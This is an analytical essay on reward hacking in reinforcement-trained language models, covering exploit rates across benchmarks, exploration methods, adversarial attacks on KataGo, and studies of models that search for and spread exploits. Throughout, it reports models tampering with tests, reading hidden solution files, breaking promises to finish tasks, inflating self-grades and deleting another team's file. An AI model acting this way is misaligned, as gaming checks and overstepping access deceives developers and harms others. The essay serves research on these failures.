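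Other developers' models only partly fit the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9% of cases, and four OpenAI models that had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning used them in 6.8% to 11.8%. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never used exploits on the standard tasks, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet used them in 3.9% of cases.

Making the tasks harder to solve honestly had a more consistent effect. All 13 models used exploits more often when the benchmark had larger datasets and tighter limits but no new loopholes. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and even Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.2%. These tests involved no training, but the result fits the idea that an exploit becomes more attractive when honest attempts fail more often.

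### Whether more compute has to mean more cheating

Developers who spend more on training can also spend more on repairing rewards. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, protecting files and making checks stricter cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often the models succeeded. Repairing the reward before training is even better, because the reward doesn't reinforce an exploit that earns nothing extra, however long the run is.

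Repairs probably work best against exploits with large gains, because these spread quickly and show up in the rollouts, where developers can notice them. An exploit that adds 0.01 to the reward has almost no visible effect on the average. Deng and colleagues also cite reports that loopholes have begun to appear faster than developers can filter or fix them.

Some evidence from recent models suggests that cheating does not simply increase with capability. The UK AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and the models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates for three successive OpenAI models were 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%. CyberScoop reports that the researchers found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that they blame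 training and alignment techniques instead. Even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the problem could get worse, because more capable models may cheat more effectively.

The differences are much larger in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. It lists how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

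Developers' choices probably matter a great deal to how often a model cheats, since compute alone is unlikely to explain a nearly eightyfold difference between current models. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had cheating rates of 8.0% and 18.6%, so rates can differ by more than a factor of two within one company and generation.

But we can't conclude from these rates that extra compute is harmless either, because the models also differ in size, training tasks, rewards, repairs and safety training. If a company doubled the length of its runs and closed twice as many loopholes, its cheating rate could stay the same even though each change had a large effect. The tests also count failures other than exploits that earn reward. In one of them, Faisal writes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was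 using. That is a serious failure, but we can't tell from it whether training ever rewarded anything similar, or by how much.

To isolate the effect of compute, a researcher would have to train the same model on the same tasks and rewards, change only the run length or batch size, and measure the same exploit throughout. The extended runs by Wong and colleagues come close to this for run length, but no experiment described here does it for an exploit that gains only one percentage point.

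## What stronger exploration changes

Longer runs and larger batches do little to teach a behavior that the policy never produces. *POPE* (2026) reports this for hard problems that no attempt solves. One remedy is exploration, which means deliberately sampling behavior that the policy would seldom produce. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that language models need exploration to get the full benefit of reinforcement learning. Developers use it to find better legitimate solutions, but it can also find exploits.

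Suppose exploration raises the probability of the coding exploit from 0.001 to 0.01, while its reward advantage stays at 0.01. It then takes 300 rollouts instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of sampling the exploit at least once. Without noise, the exploit reaches a probability of one half after 54,000 updates instead of 506,000. With noise, the effect of the reward advantage grows as large as the noise after about 240,000 rollouts instead of 2.4 million.

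Whether the exploit grows faster depends on how the training program treats the extra samples. Some programs correct for exploration, and here would give each sampled exploit about a tenth of its usual weight. The average update toward the exploit is then the same as without exploration, so exploration only makes the exploit easier to find and the updates less noisy.

### Five ways to explore

| Method | How often training samples the exploit | Reward being maximized | Does it favor exploits over other rare behavior? |
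|---|---|---|---|
| Higher sampling temperature | More often, like most rare outputs | Unchanged | No |
| Entropy bonus | More often as training proceeds | Adds a reward for varied outputs | No |
| Novelty reward | More often until the exploit is familiar | Adds a temporary reward for anything new | No, unless the search also selects for high scores |
| Best-of-k objective | Depends on how hard the task is | Rewards the best of several attempts | Indirectly, on tasks that honest work rarely solves |
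| Trained adversary | Often in the adversary, no change in the main policy | Gives the adversary a reward of its own | Yes |

Temperature is the simplest to change. Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before converting the logits to probabilities. At T = 1.5, odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 100, the tenfold increase in the example above. An exploit with a probability of one in a million becomes a hundred times as common.

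But the temperature applies to every token a language model writes. Suppose a program has 300 tokens and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Then 74% of its programs contain no mistakes. If each token is a two-way choice between right and wrong, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers per-token accuracy to 99% and leaves only 5% of programs without a mistake. The model would try the exploit more often but carry it out correctly much less often, and its honest programs would also fail more often.

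An entropy bonus adds α × H to the objective, where H is the entropy of the policy's outputs and α sets the size of the bonus. In the two-way choice, the exploit then grows as if its gain were

Δ + α × ln((1 − p)/p).

With α = 0.01 and p = 0.001, this is 0.079, so the exploit initially grows about eight times as fast as it would without the bonus. Most of that growth comes from the bonus rather than the exploit's reward. The policy would eventually use an exploit with a gain of 0.01 in 73% of rollouts, and one with no gain in 50%.

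An entropy bonus makes rare outputs more common, and most rare outputs from a language model are nonsense. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried three coefficients for this bonus in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. The largest, 0.005, could make the model collapse, and even with the smaller ones performance could decline during training.

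A novelty reward gives the policy a bonus for reaching situations it has seldom seen. If the bonus were 0.1/√n for the nth sighting, it would shrink each time and exceed the coding exploit's own gain only for the first 99 sightings. The bonus can therefore speed up a rare behavior's growth when it would otherwise be slowest, after which the ordinary reward determines whether the behavior stays. The effect on discovery can be large. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) tested such a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with sparse rewards. After 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for an agent without it.

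Some methods look for new situations by direct search instead of training a policy to seek them. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a program that returns to promising points in a game and tries random actions from there. It solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring sequence of moves used a bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect 1,000-point gems indefinitely. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a search that continues from the highest-scoring positions and breaks ties in favor of unfamiliar ones. It found another, previously undocumented, endless source of points. When the player touches a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points, and the player can go back for a new key.

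These searches kept whatever scored highest, so they favored bugs that could raise the score indefinitely. In both cases, the researchers had to filter out the bugs to get the behavior they wanted. Because the gains were enormous, we can't tell from these results whether a search would also pick out an exploit that scores only one percent higher.

Another approach is to count a task as solved if any of k attempts passes, an objective often called pass@k. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that this multiplies each task's gradient by

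k(1 − s)^(k − 1),

where s is the policy's pass rate on the task. With k = 8, the factor is 0.013 for a pass rate of 60% and about 7.5 for a pass rate of 1%. The coding exploit's gain of 0.01 would therefore count as only about 0.0001, while an exploit that raised the pass rate from 1% to 2% would count as about 0.07.

The objective doesn't change the direction of the update on any single task, so it doesn't favor exploits over honest work there. But it shifts training toward tasks that honest attempts rarely solve, where exploits compete with the fewest honest solutions.

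Best-of-k training has mixed effects on single-attempt accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that it kept outputs more varied. On a set of puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 12.9% right in a single attempt after ordinary training, 17.9% after best-of-k training, and 30.8% after best-of-k training followed by ordinary training. A 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with best-of-k training alone (44.5%) than with ordinary training (45.2%). *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) cites other work in which single-attempt accuracy fell. Barakat and colleagues attribute such losses to interference from the rarely solved tasks.

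The fifth method is to train a separate model, called an adversary, to look for flaws. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to write poor responses that a reward model scores highly. The adversary exposed flaws in large reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Adding its responses to a reward model's training data made that reward model harder to exploit.

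An adversary can have a large incentive to use an exploit that gives the main policy almost no extra reward. Suppose the adversary earns a reward of 1 only if it passes the coding tests dishonestly. The exploit then earns 0.61 on average and honest work earns 0, so the gain is 0.61 instead of 0.01. By the two-option formula, the exploit would reach a probability of one half after about 8,300 updates instead of 506,000. Rewarding the adversary this way requires some means of recognizing dishonest passes, such as a second set of tests that the adversary cannot touch. The main policy does not learn the exploit from this search unless the developer trains it on the adversary's outputs, and the developer can repair the tests first.

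Most of these methods depend on what the model itself tries, so a model could in principle influence its own exploration and therefore what it learns. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility.

### What self-play missed in Go

The best comparison between long training that doesn't look for flaws and a search that does comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself, which is called self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a version of KataGo that had been trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days. They expected self-play to have removed the weaknesses that were easy to find.

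Each adversary played all its games against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game in the adversary's favor. After training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training used, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this trick completely.

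Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary against the patched program. The adversary found a more serious weakness: it could get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, called a cyclic group, and then capture the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program played without lookahead. Against the original program, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The adversary was not good at Go in general and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert,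 learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary eventually lost all 50 games against an updated network that examined only 32 positions per move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

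*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense in later networks and also tested two other defenses. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. New adversaries beat all three defenses.

| Defense | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the defender's |
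|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | Variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% (fine-tuning only) |
| Practice on ring positions | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Ring with a small group inside it | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Elongated ring | 81% | under 5% |

The vision transformer lost 78% of its games to a ring attack, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

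The defenses made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more positions per move. The elongated-ring attack won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that another ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 positions and 27% at 65,536. But another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders.

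They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only against an equal with the same habits has little incentive to explore. KataGo's developer gave a similar explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, saying that rings are rare in self-play, so the program has too little data to learn to handle them. An opponent who knew the trick could win the whole game with it, so the weakness survived because the trick seldom came up in training games, not because exploiting it gained too little.

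A narrow exploit can survive an enormous amount of training even when a directed search could find it with far less compute, so a long training run that never turns up an exploit is weak evidence that none exists. A directed search can still take a lot of compute, though. The ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, and it had a large gain to learn from. A search for an exploit worth one percentage point would face the same noise as ordinary training, unless the adversary was rewarded specifically for dishonest passes.

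Training a language model against a fixed set of tests resembles the adversary's training more than KataGo's, because the tests stay the same while the policy looks for ways to score. The main difference is the starting point. Wang and colleagues gave their adversary random initial weights, partly so that it would look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger ordinary player. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started the adversary that found the two-stone trick from an early version of the ring adversary. A language model usually starts with strong honest habits that make it less likely to try something strange, and exploration methods weaken this protection.

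### When the honest solution goes untried

Exploration can also remove an exploit's advantage. If the policy found an honest method that passed the coding tests 70% of the time, the exploit would go from earning 0.01 more reward than the honest alternative to earning 0.09 less.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) shows what can happen when a model never tries the honest method. The researchers converted a set of small grid games into text for language models. In some of the games, the model trains on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers want. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games.

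In Boat Race, the model is supposed to go around a circuit and earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Trained models of every size learned to step back and forth on a single arrow. The two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model not trained on the game, completed laps and averaged 24.1 in observed reward and 48.4 in hidden reward.

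Completing laps thus earned slightly more of the reward that training was increasing. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that a perfect maximizer would have given up the exploit. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the trained models kept it because they never sampled a policy of completing laps. They found the back-and-forth trick immediately, and training reinforced it before they tried anything else. Training can miss a small gain in this way whether the gain comes from honest behavior or from an exploit.

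Standard ways to increase exploration did not help. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and a coefficient of 0.1 made the models' outputs incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the bonus varies individual tokens, but finding a better strategy requires the model to follow an unfamiliar route for many moves.

Another game, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut across a tile. Crossing the tile lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always counts as a violation in the hidden reward. Prompts that encouraged exploration made the model explore more at first, but it settled on the shortcut as soon as it found it. Showing the model ten of its previous moves instead of two made no difference, and neither did a training method that assigned credit to individual moves.

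Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures in both games to poor exploration. That seems right for Boat Race, where the observed reward slightly favors laps. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward when the supervisor is away, so a model that explored thoroughly would still use it then. Only changing the reward would fix that. The study used groups of four attempts, which makes a rare strategy hard to find, and it did not test novelty rewards or best-of-k objectives.

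Developers may combine exploration with a change to the reward. *SAGE* (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries so that a search engine would find better documents, but the model tended to copy the original query. The researchers added a penalty for exact copies and a prompt that encouraged new rewrites, and called both measures "forced exploration". However, the penalty also reduces the reward for copying, so it could discourage the exploit even if the model found no better rewrite.

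## When the trained model looks for exploits itself

The exploration methods described so far change which outputs the training program samples. A capable model can also explore within a single attempt. It can read the test files, work out what the grader checks, try a trick and see whether it works. If it finds an exploit, it can use it immediately, without any change to its weights.

This leads to a serious objection to the view that small gains go unlearned:

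1. On many tasks, a model earns more reward if it first works out what will score well.
2. The exploits differ from task to task, but the way of finding them is much the same. Updates from all these tasks therefore strengthen a single habit of searching, as they would any other behavior that works on many tasks.
3. The trained model applies the habit to new tasks. There it can find exploits that training never rewarded, including ones whose gains were too small for training to teach them one at a time.

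If all three steps hold, the starting probability of any particular exploit hardly matters, and the clean-maximizer argument may apply to the trained model after all. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a similar reason to expect models that pursue reward in general. Training might favor a single goal that applies everywhere because it reinforces that goal in more circumstances than a rote habit, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test. The essay calls this outcome far from certain.

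### Whether the habit pays

Searching takes time that the model could have spent on the task, and many searches find nothing. Suppose one search in twenty succeeds, and a success raises the chance of passing the tests from 60% to 100%. Searching then adds 0.4 ÷ 20 = 0.02 to the average pass rate. If the lost time lowers the pass rate by 0.005, the net gain is 0.015. If it lowers the pass rate by 0.03, the net effect is a loss of 0.01, and training tends to make searching rarer.

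Now suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each with its own exploit. In a run of 59,000 rollouts, the model has only about a 3% chance of finding any particular exploit, but it searches for exploits about 590 times and succeeds about 30 times. Training therefore has far more opportunity to reinforce the habit of searching than to reinforce any one exploit.

However, the habit of looking for exploits also brings only a small gain, so noise can hide it too. By the random-walk formula, a net gain of 0.015 takes about 108,000 rollouts to match the noise. That is nearly twice as many as in an average LeetCode run by Deng and colleagues, but only about seven updates of 16,384 rollouts each. The objection is therefore much stronger for large training runs than for small experiments.

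Working out how a task is graded may also raise reward when there is nothing to exploit, since a programmer who knows what the tests check can write code that handles those cases properly. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, studied part of the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model o3, before any safety training. Reasoning about grading and oversight became more common on both engineering tasks and alignment tests, even where the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Yet the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in the training environments remained very low, so successful exploits were probably not the main thing reinforcing this reasoning. If so, fixing loopholes would not be enough to prevent it.

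A habit that becomes more common during training doesn't necessarily earn more reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct test by Anthropic. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. Thinking about the grader evidently helped the model earn reward, though the result doesn't show whether it did so through exploits or through honest work that fit the grader better.

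Looking for an exploit can even save effort. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model has to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight steps with the available tools. OpenAI's o3 took only two steps to list the files, find one that contained the answers and copy them out.

A model sometimes follows an exploit even when finding it takes a lot of reasoning. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes tests in which a model had to output a number and a hint suggested that the grader would reward something other than what the instructions asked for. In one version, the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. A late training checkpoint of o3 decoded the hint by reasoning alone and then followed it. But training may have penalized long reasoning only slightly, so this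 doesn't show what the model would do if searching used up time it needed for the task.

### Turner's objection

The second step assumes that training strengthens a general interest in what scores well. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* gives reasons to doubt this. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Training on reward does not specifically select for such agents, because it equally favors pursuing anything that always accompanies reward, as with Carlsmith's gold coins. Turner adds that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness without making it what they mainly care about.

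But he also acknowledged that if a model trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thinking about reward might help with all of them, while each task-specific habit helps with only one. This is essentially the second step of the objection.

In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano argued that a policy of choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. Lukas Finnveden suggested that a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by reasoning about which action will get the highest rating. Steve Byrnes replied that features of training other than reward, such as regularization, which discourages some settings of the weights, can favor a different policy even if it consistently earns a little less.

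Whether Finnveden or Byrnes is right probably depends on the tasks. If what the grader rewards differs slightly from what the developer wants on almost every task, the updates add up, and Finnveden's argument is strong. If most tests measure what the developer wants, a model gains little from thinking about the grader rather than just doing the work, and Byrnes's reply is stronger. The writer Gwern went further than Finnveden and argued, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since specified that his essay is about policy-gradient training.

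In his follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that models rarely try to change the reward signal itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude toward modifying its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One commenter replied that models like o3 still seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with tests, and that they sometimes pursue this in novel ways that training never explicitly rewarded. Another doubted that the distinction matters much in practice, except in the unusual case where a model can overwrite the reward.

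The second commenter seems right about exploits in general, since a model whose only goal is for its code to pass the tests already has a reason to look for ways around them. Whether it would also look for exploits that pay only slightly more depends on its goal. If the goal is to pass, an extra 0.01 for unnecessary comments doesn't help once the program passes. Only a model whose goal is the highest possible score would keep looking.

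### Sensitivity to what the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents might say that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers double ones, with the preferences reversed for the other copy. If each copy tends to write code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

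The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, using three choices of coding style and 14 coding tests. The model became more inclined to side with the grader over training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

In another test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

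Højmark and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to hack. In OpenAI's original GPT-OSS 120B, changing the grader's supposed preference between two ways of building a list in code shifted the model's choice by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points in the version trained to hack. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. This supports the third step of the objection, because reinforcing hacks made the models more responsive to the grader on a choice unrelated to cheating.

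The style experiments also come closer than most to testing small gains. Changing the quotation marks made no difference to whether a program worked, but the models did it anyway. However, they didn't have to discover which style the grader rewarded, because the documents described it. The documents also didn't describe the advantage as tiny, and one reported that code in the rewarded style passed 96% of quality checks. A model that uses a clearly described advantage might still overlook a slight one or ignore it.

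### Finding an exploit during the task

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models find exploits by themselves. Its testbed, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, consists of text games with planted loopholes. The model can access a simulated file system that may contain the solution or the game's flawed source code, and the testbed automatically records when the model uses a loophole.

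In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and remembered the earlier games. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games before they found the file with the secret word. Once a model had used the file, it nearly always did so again. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this setting.

Memory can explain the repetition without any change in the model's weights, because a model that remembers the file's location doesn't have to search for it again. Differences between models may also explain part of the pattern, since models that hack readily account for more of the games that follow a hack. Searching carried almost no penalty, because looking through files did not count as a turn in the game, so the experiment can't show whether a habit of searching would persist under a large penalty.

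A model can also be willing to use an exploit without being in the habit of looking for one. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the solution file every time the prompt told them where it was, but never when they had to find it themselves, even if it was in their starting directory. The other three models hacked less often as the researchers hid the file more thoroughly.

A model's behavior with one loophole also did not predict its behavior with another, although the objection would suggest it should if a single general habit were at work. In a larger comparison of 12 models, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of its sessions. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of sessions but tampered with the opponent's instructions in only 5.7%. Some loopholes were harder to find than others, which may explain part of this. Still, the results look more like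 separate tendencies than one drive to score as high as possible.

A model may also learn of an exploit from another model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

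The cheaters all wrote their own code instead of copying the teammate's, and some agents cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that statement, 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty team record cheated. So one sentence about how the work is judged can lead to cheating that might otherwise take many rounds of reinforcement to produce. A developer who tests a model by itself could also greatly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

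Vaid suggests that agents who see an accepted cheat may cheat because it seems to give permission or because it shows them a method that works. Both probably contribute. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, which removed most of the apparent permission, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheat still cheated.

The effect lasted only while the earlier conversation remained in the agents' context. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. We would expect this if the weights stay fixed, but training on such conversations could make the habit last.

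Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw a cheat accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Together with the low cheating rates of some models in Gray Swan's tests, this suggests that a capable model can recognize an exploit without using it.

### Whether a small gain is enough

A model that searches for exploits by reasoning can recognize only some kinds of small gain. If the grader's source code adds 0.01 for every comment, the model can read this and pad its program with comments. But if one approach passes 61% of the time and another 60%, the difference isn't written in any file, and the model would need tens of thousands of attempts to discover it by experiment. Searching therefore restores the clean-maximizer argument mainly for gains that a model can read or calculate.

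Small gains also rarely justify a search. Under the earlier assumptions, a search lowers reward by 0.005 and succeeds one time in twenty. If the exploit adds only 0.01 each time it is used, searching for it gains 0.0005 per use on average, so the model would have to use the exploit more than ten times for the search to raise its expected reward. Even a perfect maximizer wouldn't search for such an exploit if it expected to use it only once. But a model that is already searching for large exploits may find small ones without losing any more reward.

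The model's later behavior depends partly on which gains training rewarded. With group normalization, a bonus of 0.01 can produce as large an advantage as the difference between passing and failing does. Training would then also reinforce whatever reasoning led to the bonus, and the model could learn that small additions to its score are worth pursuing.

None of the studies described here varies the size of the gain while keeping the task and the exploit the same. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that changed something related, including those by Roth and colleagues. Another study, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), measured how failure, criticism and threats affected cheating in three models.

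| What the researchers changed | Likely effect on the gain | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Made the games harder (Roth and colleagues) | Larger, because honest play wins less often | More cheating in most models and games |
| Told models that they would be rewarded, punished or replaced (Roth and colleagues) | More at stake | Little change, and less cheating in two models |
| Threatened to shut the model down (*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*) | More at stake | 67%, compared with 68% without pressure |
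| Repeated failure and criticism (*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*) | Unclear | Increased from 68% to 86% |

The results for harder games don't fit a perfect maximizer, which would use an exploit that had no downside and was sure to work whenever honest play had any chance of losing. They would fit either a model that weighs the gain against some reluctance to cheat or one that looks for exploits only when it gets stuck. The effect of repeated failure suggests the second explanation. If the model calculated what it stood to gain from cheating, we would expect threats and promises to matter more than they did.

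Models also cheat when they aren't stuck. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the seven agents it tested took them in 20.8% to 76.1% of cases. The agents cheated least, in 16.3% of cases, on a classification task whose data contained nothing to learn, even though honest work should have achieved little there. How often they cheat evidently depends on the type of shortcut as well as the gain.

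*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a setup where an exploit can pay only slightly more than honest behavior. A model answers a question, grades its own answer from 0 to 1, and receives the grade as its reward. Claiming a 1 therefore earns more than an honest grade, even when the honest grade is 0.99. The models did inflate their grades, as this reasoning predicts, but a general increase doesn't show whether a model would raise a 0.99 to a 1.

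Researchers could test whether the size of the reward matters by offering a model the same exploit on the same task, stating what the exploit is worth, and changing only that amount, from 0.4 to 0.04 to 0.004. A perfect reward maximizer would use the exploit equally often each time.
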